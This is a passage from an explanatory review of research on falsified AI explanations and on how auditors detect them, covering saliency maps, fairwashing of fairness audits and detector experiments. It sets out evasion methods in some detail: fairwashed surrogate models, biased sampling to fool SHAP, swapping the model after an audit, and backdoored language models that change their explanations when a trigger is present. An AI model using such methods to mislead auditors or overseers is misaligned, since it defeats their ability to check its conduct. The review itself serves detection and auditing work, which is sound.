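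The paper's introduction states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in its table, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. One-sided arguments made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but the increase was larger for right answers, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was wrong.

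Participants were most satisfied with the argument in favour. They said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not describe how the first model had worked. Reasoning traces may also be unfaithful, but they at least come from the model that gave the answer.

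### Who notices, and when

To notice a false explanation, a person has to look at it and have something to compare it with, but many people barely look. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and, for most participants, an explanation. To filter out careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, although they had all passed an ordinary attention test.

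The 283 participants in the analysis spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, and those who decided fastest did no worse than the others, so they weren't just clicking through. They could get most of the benefit from the suggestion itself. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well, and they placed it in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

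Participants spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI's suggestion matched their first choice. A false explanation is therefore least likely to be noticed when it accompanies a decision the recipient already expected. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and gets a prediction of pneumonia has little reason to study the heatmap, even if it highlights the wrong area.

Knowledge of the subject helps the most. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time even with no explanation, compared with 46.7% for those who could not solve it. The effect of easy questions in the study by Fan and colleagues also suggests that knowledge helps. This knowledge lets people reject a wrong answer, but it would not help them notice falsified reasons for a correct decision. The law students knew exactly what a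 fair model should leave out, and this made the sanitised summaries more convincing to them.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested deceptive AI explanations of news headlines and found that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more easily misled. Explanations with no logical connection to the headline influenced people less, so readers seem to notice some bad reasoning.

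Fan and colleagues found that older and more educated participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones. The gap was 1.07 points for those aged 65 and over, although few participants were that old. It was almost 0.6 points for people with a bachelor's or master's degree and about 0.2 for the least educated. People who strongly trusted AI beforehand lowered their trust the most when an answer was wrong, but they still trusted wrong answers more than other participants did.

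Average trust fell only slightly during the experiment, from 4.9 to about 4.5 over the 40 questions, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong. A deceiver who falsified only a few explanations would give people much less reason to become suspicious.

Someone who has just been refused a loan has a stronger motive to read the explanation closely than these participants did. They may notice a wrong income figure or a reason that can't apply to them, but reading more carefully will not reveal that the bank has deleted "gender" from the explanation.

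## What can be proved about detection

A regulator who collects thousands of decisions and explanations from one system can look for contradictions that no single applicant would see. Schneider and colleagues proved two theorems about a checker who has the inputs, the reported decisions and the explanations, but not the model. One describes a lie that no such checker can detect, and the other a way to expose an omission.

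### A consistent lie

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its owner swaps the two names in every report. For a photograph of a cat, the owner reports "dog" and presents the heatmap the network computed for "cat" as the heatmap for "dog". Nobody can detect this swap from the outputs alone, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Take the training photographs and swap their labels, so that every cat carries the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat".
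2. An honest network for these labels can be identical to the original one, except that its two outputs have exchanged names.
3. For every photograph, this honest network gives the same label and the same heatmap as the lying owner. Any test that flags the owner therefore also flags the honest network.

Someone who knows what a cat looks like could see the problem from one photograph. Schneider and colleagues conclude that detecting such lies requires domain knowledge, such as a set of correctly labelled examples.

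The theorem shows only that some lies are undetectable. Its proof requires consistent lying, so it doesn't cover an employee who reverses a few decisions out of dislike. It also requires each reversed decision to keep the heatmap of the original decision. In the toy network used earlier to explain Grad-CAM, the map for "grant" was bright in the top left and the map for "refuse" in the bottom right. An honest network with swapped labels would explain "refuse" with a map that is bright in the top left. An employee who changes "grant" to "refuse" and shows the original network's map for "refuse" presents one that is bright in the bottom right. The proof doesn't cover that lie, even if the employee reverses every decision.

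Schneider and colleagues suggest that a similar theorem holds for a deceiver who reports true decisions but reverses the sign of every score. They give no proof, and the claim seems to be wrong for simple models. If a bank decides by a weighted sum, reversing all the weights also reverses the decisions, so no honestly explained weighted sum would produce both the true decisions and the reversed scores.

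Anders and colleagues proved that a second network can match a neural network's outputs on all realistic inputs and have almost any gradient map. A checker who sees only realistic inputs therefore can't rule out that a false gradient map is the real map of some unusual network with the same outputs. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, though, so a false map can still be suspicious.

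### Two job applications that differ in one word

Suppose a company uses omission to hide "he" and "she" in its explanations, and a checker finds these two applications:

| | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | he led a team of five | she led a team of five |
| Reported decision | Hire | Reject |
| Score of "he" or "she" | 0 | 0 |

The two texts differ in only one word, so that word must have caused the different decisions. According to the explanations, neither "he" nor "she" had any influence. The explanations are therefore wrong. This proves the omission theorem, which assumes that the same model made both decisions and that the company applies the omission consistently.

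Real applications usually contain several such words, including "his" and "him". The argument still works if the company hides all of them. If we change the words one at a time until application A becomes application B, the decision must change at some step, because it differs between the start and the end. The texts just before and after that step form the required pair.

But such a pair doesn't prove that anyone falsified the explanations, because an honest method can give a decisive word a score of zero. Suppose one filter in a network outputs 3 for "he" and 0 for "she". The rest of the text sets the score for "hire" at -0.5, and the filter's output can raise that score by at most 1. Application A then scores 0.5 and application B scores -0.5, so the network accepts A and rejects B.

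In application A, the response is already past the maximum, so a slightly stronger response would not change the score. Grad-CAM multiplies the response by the gradient, which is therefore zero, so it gives "he" a score of 0. In application B, the response itself is zero, so "she" also gets 0. Both explanations are exactly what the agreed method produces, but they give a score of 0 to the only word that mattered.

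The pair therefore proves that the explanations are unfaithful, but not that they differ from the reference explanation. Running Grad-CAM on the actual model would show whether they differ. Collecting more pairs wouldn't, because this network would produce the same zeros every time.

For a weighted sum, the pair is much stronger evidence. If both explanations are honest, a zero for "he" in the explanation of "hire" means that "he" did not help the applicant, and a zero for "she" in the explanation of "reject" means that "she" did not hurt. Replacing "he" with "she" could then never turn a hire into a rejection. This holds even if the explanations leave out negative contributions, as those of Schneider and colleagues do.

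### Finding a pair or making one

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not contain a suitable pair. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, only about a million of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word texts differ from a given text in exactly one word. Two applicants will therefore almost never submit texts that differ only in "he" and "she". Pairs that differ in one answer are far more common among forms with a few tick boxes.

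The pair must also lie close to the point where the decision changes. An applicant with outstanding qualifications would get the job with either word, so such a pair would reveal nothing even if the model uses gender.

More data helps because the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. A thousand applications give 499,500 pairs, and two thousand give 1,999,000. But for long texts, even millions of pairs may not include a useful one.

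A checker who can submit new inputs can make pairs instead of waiting for them. For example, they can change the gendered words in copies of 200 real applications and submit the copies. They can also concentrate on borderline cases, where a small change is most likely to affect the decision.

The owner may recognise the test and answer it differently from ordinary applications, just as the disguised models of Slack and colleagues were built to respond differently to artificial records. An application with a few changed words looks more realistic than a record full of random noise, but the owner could still recognise the test if several applications are nearly identical.

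### Fairwashed imitations of a model

Most of the later formal results concern fairness audits, not saliency maps. The auditor wants to know whether a company treats two groups equally. The usual measure is the parity gap, the difference in approval rates between the groups, which LaundryML tries to keep small. If the company explains its decisions at all, it typically provides a simple imitation of the real model, such as a rule list or a small decision tree.

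*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) studies an auditor who represents people with a complaint. The auditor has their records, their group membership and the decisions they received. The auditor can query the imitation but can't run the company's own model.

Their impossibility result is that an honest but imperfect imitation of an unfair model will usually look fairer than the model. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the imitation also approves, and F the share of the model's refusals that the imitation wrongly approves. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

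parity gap of the imitation = (T − F) × parity gap of the model

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 20 points. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the imitation approves 58% of men and 42% of women. The gap shrinks to 16 points, even though nobody meant to hide anything. Only a perfect imitation, with T = 1 and F = 0, would keep the full gap.

So a gap that is smaller in the imitation than in the model doesn't prove deception. The result doesn't mean that deliberate fairwashing is undetectable. To remove the rest of the gap, the bank has to make the imitation err in different directions for men and women:

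| Imitation | T for men | F for men | T for women | F for women | Parity gap | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 16 points | 90% |
| Fairwashed | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 points | 86% |

Overall agreement with the model barely changes, so it is a poor warning sign. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports the same result from experiments on four datasets. The fairwashed imitations were at most half as unfair as the models they explained, yet agreed with them in more than 81% of cases on the hardest dataset and more than 96% on the easiest. Agreement was similar for people outside the group the imitation was built for.

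The differences between the columns for men and women are much more revealing. Shamsabadi and colleagues' detector, FRAUD-Detect, combines them into a single number (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two groups' error rates are identical) and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. In one test on criminal records, halving the imitation's parity gap quadrupled this number.

The detector's robustness against a company that knows how it works depends on the threshold, although Shamsabadi and colleagues describe it as robust even in that case. For one model with a parity gap of 0.214, a company could stay below a threshold of 0.2 with an imitation that had no gap. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107, so it could hide half of the unfairness. A stricter threshold would make unfairness harder to hide but also flag more honest imitations that happen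 to fit one group better.

FRAUD-Detect has an advantage because the people who complain supply their own records and decisions, whereas a company that supplies the data can choose a flattering sample. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019) presents an algorithm that picks a fair-looking subset of an unfair dataset while keeping the subset's overall distribution close to the original. Even an idealised detector with full information failed to spot the selection using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions.

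*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) applies the idea to explanations. SHAP compares an input with a background sample, and a company can choose that sample to make a sensitive feature appear less important. This worked on four fairness datasets without any change to the model, and an auditor with limited access to the data and model would have struggled to detect it.

### Claims that go beyond the proofs

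*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a May 2026 survey by Popoola and Sheppard, gives a more pessimistic account of detection than the papers it cites. It attributes impossibility or hardness results to several earlier papers that don't contain them.

Anders and colleagues proved that manipulated networks exist for existing explanation methods, and then proposed modified methods that are much harder to manipulate. The survey's introduction instead credits them with proving that no post-hoc method satisfying certain axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The survey later corrects this, more accurately describing the work as "specific attack constructions rather than a universal impossibility theorem". Their work also contradicts the survey's statement that they proved the problem unfixable for post-hoc methods.

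Popoola and Sheppard list the work of Shamsabadi and colleagues under "detection impossibility", although its main practical contribution is a detector. They also credit Aïvodji and colleagues' 2021 paper with a proof that fairwashing remains possible when predictions are public, but the evidence in that paper comes from experiments.

The strongest claim is that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm could solve every large case in a reasonable time. Popoola and Sheppard cite Carranza and colleagues (2023) for this, but the paper in their reference list is titled *Deceptive alignment monitoring*, a different subject. They give no proof of their own, so the claim has no visible support.

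The survey does offer its own impossibility result. It argues that any explanation method that only queries a model will give identical explanations for some pair of fair and unfair models. The proof sketch uses a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly in all other cases, much like the disguised models of Slack and colleagues. This works only if the model can tell the queries from real cases. That is a real danger for LIME and SHAP, but the sketch does not establish the survey's claim that the limit is permanent. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, which needs more than queries.

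### What the auditor knows in advance

Domain knowledge solves the cat and dog problem, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* examines how much it helps in a fairness audit. An auditor sends a platform a batch of cases, which the platform may answer differently than it would for its users. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they are plausible given what the auditor knows about the task.

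If the platform knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always fool the auditor. Some set of answers must be both fair and plausible, since otherwise the auditor could have declared the platform unfair without an audit. The platform can find such a set and submit it. An auditor who relies on a public dataset to judge plausibility is therefore easy to fool, because the platform can see the dataset too.

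An auditor with a private set of labelled cases can count how often a platform's answers disagree with the labels. The paper treats the auditor's n labels as a point in n-dimensional space, with all plausible answers within a distance τ of it. The fair answers form a flat surface at a distance δ from the labels. A dishonest platform moves its true answers to the nearest point on that surface, and the auditor detects this if that point is more than τ from the labels.

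The paper's formula for the probability of detection seems to contain a sign error, because for n = 3 and δ/τ = 0.5 it gives 125%. Working through the geometry again gives

P = 1 − (1/Wₙ) × (∫₀^φ sinⁿθ dθ + cos φ · sinⁿ⁻¹φ)

where cos φ = δ/τ and Wₙ is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The probability is then 12.5% for n = 3 and about 87% for n = 20. The paper's lower bound on the detection rate depends on the same sign and is too high.

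Two of the paper's conclusions still hold after the correction. If the auditor's own labels are perfectly fair, then δ = 0 and the auditor never detects the manipulation, and if δ = τ, the auditor always detects it.

The calculation assumes that an honest platform's answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the plausible region. When there are many cases, almost all of that region's volume lies near its edge, so under this assumption most honest platforms' answers would be barely plausible. The calculation may therefore overstate how easy manipulation is to detect.

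The paper's experiments are less encouraging, because a platform could typically hide a parity gap of 10 to 20 points. Honest models disagreed with roughly 10% to 20% of the labels, depending on the task, so a platform could change some answers without standing out. As the auditor's set grew from 100 to 5,000 labelled cases, the gap that the platform could hide shrank to zero in one of the four combinations of task and model. The task in that combination was recognising whether a celebrity is smiling, which is easy, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three combinations, the platform could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor had the largest sets.

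A second source of information about the platform can also help, even if it is unreliable. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor looks for inconsistencies between the two sources. In tests on census data, the method caught 80% of manipulations that changed decisions at random, but only 37% of those that changed as few decisions as possible.

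### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also pass an audit honestly and replace the model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, August 2026) calculates how much unfairness this can add if the new model must agree with the old one on every audited case. It cites an earlier proof that, against sufficiently flexible models, no strategy based only on queries beats choosing cases at random.

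If the auditor checks B cases, the company can increase the parity gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap. For a bank that favours men, these are the men it refused and the women it approved.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers and approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Then N = 400 + 400 = 800. If the auditor checks 200 cases, the bank can add at least 600/1,000, or 60 points, to the original 20-point gap. Even an auditor who chose the best cases to check would have to check all 800 to rule out any increase.

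Auditors usually also want their sample to reflect the model's true parity gap, so it must include people whose decisions the company has no reason to change. If the sample contains 100 men and 100 women and its gap may differ from the true one by up to 5 points, the company can add at least 67.5 points.

These figures assume a company that can give any decision to anyone outside the audit and doesn't care about accuracy. In the example, it would approve every unchecked man and refuse every unchecked woman. Verma and colleagues found much smaller increases in experiments with ordinary models. On criminal records, checking about 50 cases kept the increase very low when the company could use only logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. A large neural network comes closer to the worst case because it can memorise individual cases.

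## Detection experiments with labelled examples

A checker who has many explanations already labelled as honest or deceptive can train a classifier to label new ones. These examples are a form of domain knowledge, and without domain knowledge nobody can detect a consistent lie such as always swapping the names of cats and dogs. Schneider and colleagues prefer labelled examples to rules written by experts, and note that fake news detectors commonly learn the same way.

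### Where the labels come from

A labeller can check a reported decision against the text, but can mark an explanation as false only if they know what scores Grad-CAM would really have given. Schneider and colleagues therefore warn that labelling requires knowledge of the model and the explanation method as well as the task.

The researchers computed honest Grad-CAM explanations and falsified some of them, so nobody had to judge which were which. An auditor could do the same with their own model, but the detector would then have to work on explanations from the company's model, which may be quite different. The experiments used one network for each dataset, so they don't show whether a detector trained on one network's explanations works on another's.

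### How the detectors work

Schneider and colleagues used the IMDB film reviews and Web of Science abstracts described earlier, which the underlying networks classified with 87% and 75% accuracy, respectively. They computed explanations only for texts that the networks had not trained on, and kept only those that the honest network had classified correctly. They used 80% of these examples to train the detectors and 20% to test them.

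A detector receives three lists of numbers:

1. the text, with one number identifying each word
2. the relevance scores, one for each word, as the user sees them
3. the reported decision, with a 1 for the reported class and a 0 for every other class.

The simpler detector turns each word into a short list of learned numbers, attaches the word's relevance score, and slides filters along the result. It then adds the reported decision and passes everything through two final layers, which give the verdict. The deeper detector has six more filter layers, of which two process only the words, two process only the scores, and two process the words and scores combined.

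A score of zero for the word "wonderful" in a review is suspicious if the reported decision is "positive", because the word usually supports that decision. The same score is normal if the reported decision is "negative", because the explanations show only words that support the decision. A detector has to consider all three lists together to tell these cases apart.

### Results by type and strength of deception

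Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the falsification was very slight, accuracy rarely exceeded 60%. Once the falsification was strong enough, accuracy exceeded 90% for every type of deception. Schneider and colleagues plot accuracy against strength but don't give the thresholds as numbers. Results were similar for reviews and abstracts. In their paper's abstract, they say that the detectors catch "seemingly minor" deception with more than 80% accuracy, but that figure can't apply to the slightest falsifications.

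The deeper detector usually did better, but the simpler one did better when an altered decision came with Grad-CAM's genuine map for that decision. This task may have been easy because the researchers used only texts that the honest network had classified correctly, so every altered decision was wrong. A detector could succeed by learning to classify film reviews and flagging any reported label that differed from its own.

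That strategy would do worse in practice, because some unaltered decisions are wrong too. Even a detector that recognised every wrong label would flag 13% of the unaltered decisions about reviews and 25% of those about abstracts. It would also miss 13% of the altered decisions about reviews, since reversing a wrong label makes it right. The real detectors may have used other signs, such as weaker relevance scores for a class the network had not predicted, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

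Omission leaves no trace in a review that contains none of the hidden words. Suppose half of the test examples come from a system that hides words, and that omission changes a share f of that system's explanations. If the labels mark all of that system's explanations as deceptive, the best possible detector has

accuracy = (1 + f) / 2

With f = 20%, a detector can't exceed 60% accuracy. Accuracy on slight omissions may therefore be low partly because some examples contain nothing to detect.

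The high accuracy on larger omissions may also depend on which words were hidden. The researchers hid a fixed, randomly chosen list of words, and the training and test examples apparently shared that list. A detector could therefore learn that a zero for "wonderful" means deception without learning anything about omission in general, and it might then miss a company that hides "he" and "she".

Slight multiplicative noise was the hardest to detect. Test accuracy could be very low, and accuracy on the training examples was higher but still mostly close to chance. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the detectors did not learn which values make a score noisy.

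Falsified scores are hard to detect because honest scores also vary. Suppose the honest score for "wonderful" can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the rest of the review. Noise of strength 0.1 turns a score of 0.6 into something between 0.54 and 0.66, which is still within the honest range. Noise of strength 0.8 can turn it into anything from 0.12 to 1.08, which is often outside that range.

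A detector designed for a particular explanation method might still find slight noise. In the version of Grad-CAM for text described at the start, "this" and "film" both scored exactly 0.5, because the same single filter had responded to both. Noise multiplies each word's score by its own random factor, so the two scores might become 0.52 and 0.485. A simple rule that flags neighbouring words with almost equal scores would detect the noise at any strength, provided the system doesn't round the scores. A deceiver who knew the rule could evade it by using the same factor for both words. The trained detectors apparently did not learn any such pattern.

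### Wrong labels in the training data

Because people make mistakes when they label explanations, Schneider and colleagues also replaced up to 32% of the labels with random wrong ones. Detection accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose, but even at 32% it was often better than guessing. Wrong labels also made accuracy more erratic, especially when the falsification was slight. The main graphs show a single training run for each setting, and repeated runs gave somewhat different results.

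Random labelling errors do little harm when the sign of deception is clear. If 32% of labels are reversed and 100 deceptive training examples share an obvious sign, 68 of them still have the right label, and a network that learns the majority label will be correct. The errors do much more harm when the sign is weak. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of deceptive explanations and 40% of honest ones, with equal numbers of each. After 32% of the labels are reversed, it appears in 53.6% of the examples labelled deceptive and 46.4% of those labelled honest. The difference has shrunk from 20 points to about 7, so the detector needs far more examples to find it.

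Human errors are unlikely to be random, though. Labellers will mostly miss subtle falsifications and mark them as honest, and they will tend to miss the same kinds each time. A detector trained on those labels would learn to miss them too. The experiment therefore probably understates how harmful labelling errors would be in practice.

The lower accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. The researchers report replacing a fraction of "all labels", which could include the test labels. If so, even a perfect detector would score only 68% at the highest noise level.

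### Why most alarms can be false

An accuracy of 90% in a test where guessing gives 50% may not be high enough to act on in real life, where deceptive explanations may be much rarer than in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive explanations and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The table shows the results when it checks 10,000 explanations.

| Share that is deceptive | Deceptive explanations flagged | Honest explanations flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
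|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

If 1 in 100 explanations is deceptive, about 92% of those flagged as deceptive are honest. Nobody knows the real share of deceptive explanations, so it is unclear which row applies to a given bank or hospital.

The false alarm rate matters more than the accuracy here. A detector that catches 82% of deceptive explanations but flags 2% of honest ones is also 90% accurate when half the examples are deceptive. If 1 in 100 explanations were deceptive, 29% of its alarms would be right instead of 8%. Schneider and colleagues discuss their results in terms of accuracy, which doesn't distinguish these two detectors.

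An auditor investigating a whole company can avoid much of this problem by pooling verdicts on many explanations. For example, a detector that flags 60% of deceptive explanations and 40% of honest ones is nearly worthless for judging a single explanation. But out of 400 explanations, it would flag about 240 from a company that falsifies all of them and about 160 from an honest company, and chance would usually shift these totals by only about 10.

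Pooling works only if the company falsifies its explanations routinely. An employee who alters three decisions a year would not show up in the total. The auditor must also know how often the detector flags honest explanations from that company's kind of model. If it flags 60% of honest explanations from an unfamiliar model, pooling will lead the auditor to make a false accusation with confidence.

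### Deception the detector has not seen

Schneider and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same kinds of deception. A real deceiver can choose another kind, such as moving relevance from the word "he" to the word "experience" instead of deleting it. A deceiver who obtains a copy of the detector can also keep adjusting an explanation until it passes. The researchers expect a "cat and mouse game" between liars and detectors.

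Some evidence from a related problem suggests that detectors can generalise from one strength of manipulation to another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a classifier on images and their saliency maps to recognise images that someone had altered to cause a wrong classification. Detectors trained on strong attacks also worked well on weak ones. However, the slight noise in the text experiments was hard to detect even for detectors trained on it.

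### Images and written explanations

No published detector appears to have been trained on labelled examples to recognise falsified saliency maps of images. The closest work, like that of Zhang and colleagues, uses unfalsified maps to find altered images. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) trains its detector on gradient maps, partly because attackers use the same gradients to decide which pixels to change. *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* applies a similar idea to systems that recognise faked media, and reports high accuracy with no loss in those systems' performance.

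All of these detectors assume that the map accurately shows how the network processed the image. An attacker who can also control the map can undermine them. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* demonstrated this with altered images that changed the network's decision but kept the map looking normal.

That paper also tested a remedy using RTS, a network that draws heatmaps directly. The researchers trained RTS to draw maps for attacked images that differed from the maps for the originals. Afterwards, the maps of attacked images were easy to tell from ordinary ones, and the maps of unaltered images had hardly changed. This makes detection easier for someone who controls the explanation method, but it doesn't help a customer who receives a map from a company that wants to deceive them.

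Training a detector for falsified image maps seems feasible, at least for known attacks. The fine-tuned networks and backdoors described earlier can produce false maps in large numbers, and whoever makes the maps can label which ones are false. A detector could probably learn to recognise the smiley faces and bright squares easily. The backdoors that keep the original heatmap would be harder, because the detector would have to detect a mismatch between the map and the decision.

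For written explanations, *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) reports much higher accuracy than the text experiments with Grad-CAM. In its experiments, language models with a backdoor explained their answers both with and without the trigger in the input. Another language model, GPT-4o, was given five labelled examples and sorted the explanations with 97.5% accuracy, mainly by their quality. A simple statistical classifier reached 98.8%, but it used probabilities from the suspect model's internal layers, which an outside checker would not have.

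The 97.5% result shows that a handful of labelled examples can be enough when the explanations differ visibly in quality. Omission and slight noise are harder to detect because they leave most of a genuine explanation intact.

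## Detection experiments without domain knowledge

An auditor without labelled explanations or the suspect model itself can still estimate what honest explanations would look like. Schneider and colleagues proposed training stand-in models to copy the suspect model's reported decisions, running Grad-CAM on the stand-ins, and comparing the results with the explanations the auditor was given. Because a stand-in only approximates the suspect model, its explanations will differ somewhat from the ones given even if those are honest. The auditor therefore trains many stand-ins to see how much honest explanations vary, and becomes suspicious only if the given explanations fall outside that range.

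The auditor must know which explanation method the company claims to use and must guess a network design that suits the task. Schneider and colleagues consider this realistic because good designs for many common tasks are public. An auditor who knows nothing about the suspect model can try several designs and keep those that best reproduce its decisions.

The stand-ins learn from the reported decisions, so they also learn any consistent falsification in them, such as swapping "cat" and "dog" every time. The method also gives one result for the whole system and doesn't identify which explanations are false.

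### ConsistencyChecker

Schneider and colleagues built two tests on this idea. ConsistencyChecker compares the relevance scores directly:

1. Train 35 stand-in models on the texts and the reported decisions.
2. Run Grad-CAM on every stand-in for the reported decision, which gives 35 scores for each word in each text.
3. Average the 35 scores of each word.
4. For each stand-in, calculate the average squared difference between its scores and these averages, over all words and texts. This is the stand-in's distance.
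5. Calculate the suspect's distance in the same way.
6. Check whether the suspect's distance is unusual compared with the 35 others.

Suppose three stand-ins give the word "wonderful" scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.4, and the squared differences from it are 0.01, 0 and 0.01. If the suspect's score is 0.35, its squared difference is 0.0025, which is within that range. If the score is 0, the squared difference is 0.16, which is far outside the range.

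The last step calculates the probability, p, that an honest system would have such an extreme distance, assuming that honest distances follow a bell curve. Schneider and colleagues treat a value such as 0.05 as a strong sign of deception.

The stand-ins were convolutional text networks like the suspect, but with randomly varied designs. They had two to six filter layers, one to three final layers, and 32, 64 or 128 numbers to represent each word. Some were trained on all the available texts, others on a half or a third.

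### UsefulnessChecker

The second test, UsefulnessChecker, relies on the idea that an honest explanation should help someone predict the decision:

1. Train a classifier on 80% of the suspect's explanations to predict the reported decisions.
2. For each stand-in, train a classifier of the same design on that stand-in's explanations.
3. Measure how accurately each classifier predicts the decisions for the remaining texts.
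4. Check whether the accuracy for the suspect is unusual compared with the 35 others.

The stand-ins provide the benchmark. An accuracy of 80% is suspicious if honest explanations would allow 90%, but normal if they would allow 81%.

Because such a classifier can often predict the decision from the text alone, Schneider and colleagues redesigned it so that it couldn't separate the words from their scores. It turns each word into a single number, multiplies it by the word's relevance score, and adds the score to the product. If the number for "wonderful" is 2 and its score is 0.5, the result is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If someone has set the score to 0, the result is 0, the same as for an irrelevant word.

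### How strong the deception had to be

In both tests, detection rose with the strength of the distortion along an S-shaped curve. The tests missed most weak distortions but worked fairly well above a certain strength. Schneider and colleagues report the average p over 35 models and the highest p, which belongs to the model that was hardest to detect.

For film reviews, the tests reliably caught every model with noisy explanations only when the noise strength k reached about 0.8. Noise that strong can shrink a word's relevance score to a fifth of its true value or almost double it, and can reverse the order of two words even when one is more than eight times as relevant as the other. An auditor could not rely on these tests to detect noise of strength 0.5, which a company could add to make its model harder to copy. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the tests are still useful below 0.8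 for picking out systems that deserve a closer look.

The scientific abstracts required somewhat stronger noise than the reviews. They are harder to classify, so the stand-ins varied more in both their accuracy and their explanations.

ConsistencyChecker was much better than UsefulnessChecker at detecting omission, and Schneider and colleagues say ConsistencyChecker reliably caught even small omissions. This makes sense because a review contains many clues to the same decision. If an explanation omits "wonderful", a classifier can still predict "positive" from "enjoyable" and "nice". ConsistencyChecker detects the missing score whether or not the other words make up for it.

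The choice of stand-ins also had a large effect. On the abstracts, detection was easier when the stand-ins shared one design and differed only in their training texts than when their designs varied too. An auditor who knows the suspect model's design therefore has a considerable advantage. But if the auditor guesses wrong and trains 35 nearly identical stand-ins, an honest suspect could look like an outlier. The experiments probably don't measure this risk, because the deceptive systems seem to have come from the same family of networks as the stand-ins.

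### How far noise moves an explanation

Schneider and colleagues also calculated why weak noise is hard to detect. Let a be the honest score that the suspect model gives a word, and m the average score from the stand-ins. The honest squared gap is (a − m)². Noise replaces a with (1 + U)a, where U is a random number between −k and k. The expected gap is then

E[((1 + U)a − m)²] = (a − m)² + 2a(a − m)E[U] + a²E[U²]

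Positive and negative values of U are equally likely, so E[U] = 0 and the middle term disappears. For a number spread evenly between −k and k, E[U²] = k²/3. This leaves

expected gap = (a − m)² + a²k²/3

Omission replaces a with 0, so the gap becomes m². The table shows the results for a = 0.5 and m = 0.4.

| What the suspect system reports | Expected gap | Added by the falsification |
|---|---|---|
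| Honest score | 0.010 | 0 |
| Noise, k = 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Noise, k = 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Noise, k = 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| Omission | 0.160 | 0.150 |

At k = 0.2, the noise adds a third of the gap that already exists between an honest model and the stand-ins, and at k = 0.8 it adds more than five times that gap.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that detection is difficult when the honest gap is much larger than the part added by noise. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the test depends on how much the honest gap varies from one model to another. If every stand-in had a distance of exactly 0.010, a suspect with 0.013 would stand out clearly. If the stand-ins' distances averaged 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the same suspect would be less than one standard deviation above the average. Checking more texts helps only up to a point, because it averages out the random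 factors but doesn't make the stand-ins more alike.

Noise can even make a system look more typical. Suppose the stand-ins have an average distance of 0.03, and the suspect's honest explanations have a distance of only 0.01. Noise of strength 0.5 raises this to 0.031, almost exactly the average, so the test detects nothing unusual. Noise of strength 0.8 raises it to 0.063. This may partly explain why the hardest model to catch required such strong noise.

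### When omission escapes

Omission changes the gap by

m² − (a − m)² = a(2m − a)

so it makes an explanation look more suspicious only if the stand-ins give the word more than half the score that the suspect model does. They may not, because different networks can reach the same decisions from different words. Suppose the suspect model gives "he" a score of 0.5, but most stand-ins rely on "his" and give "he" an average of only 0.2. The honest gap would be 0.09, and the gap after omission would be 0.04. Hiding the word would bring the explanation closer to the average.

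Squaring the gaps also makes it easier to detect when one important word is omitted than when several minor ones are. If the suspect model agrees with the stand-ins, hiding a word with a score of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the total, while hiding two words with scores of 0.2 each adds only 0.08. A company therefore has a better chance of hiding its model's use of gender if the model picks it up from many weak clues than if it relies on "he" and "she".

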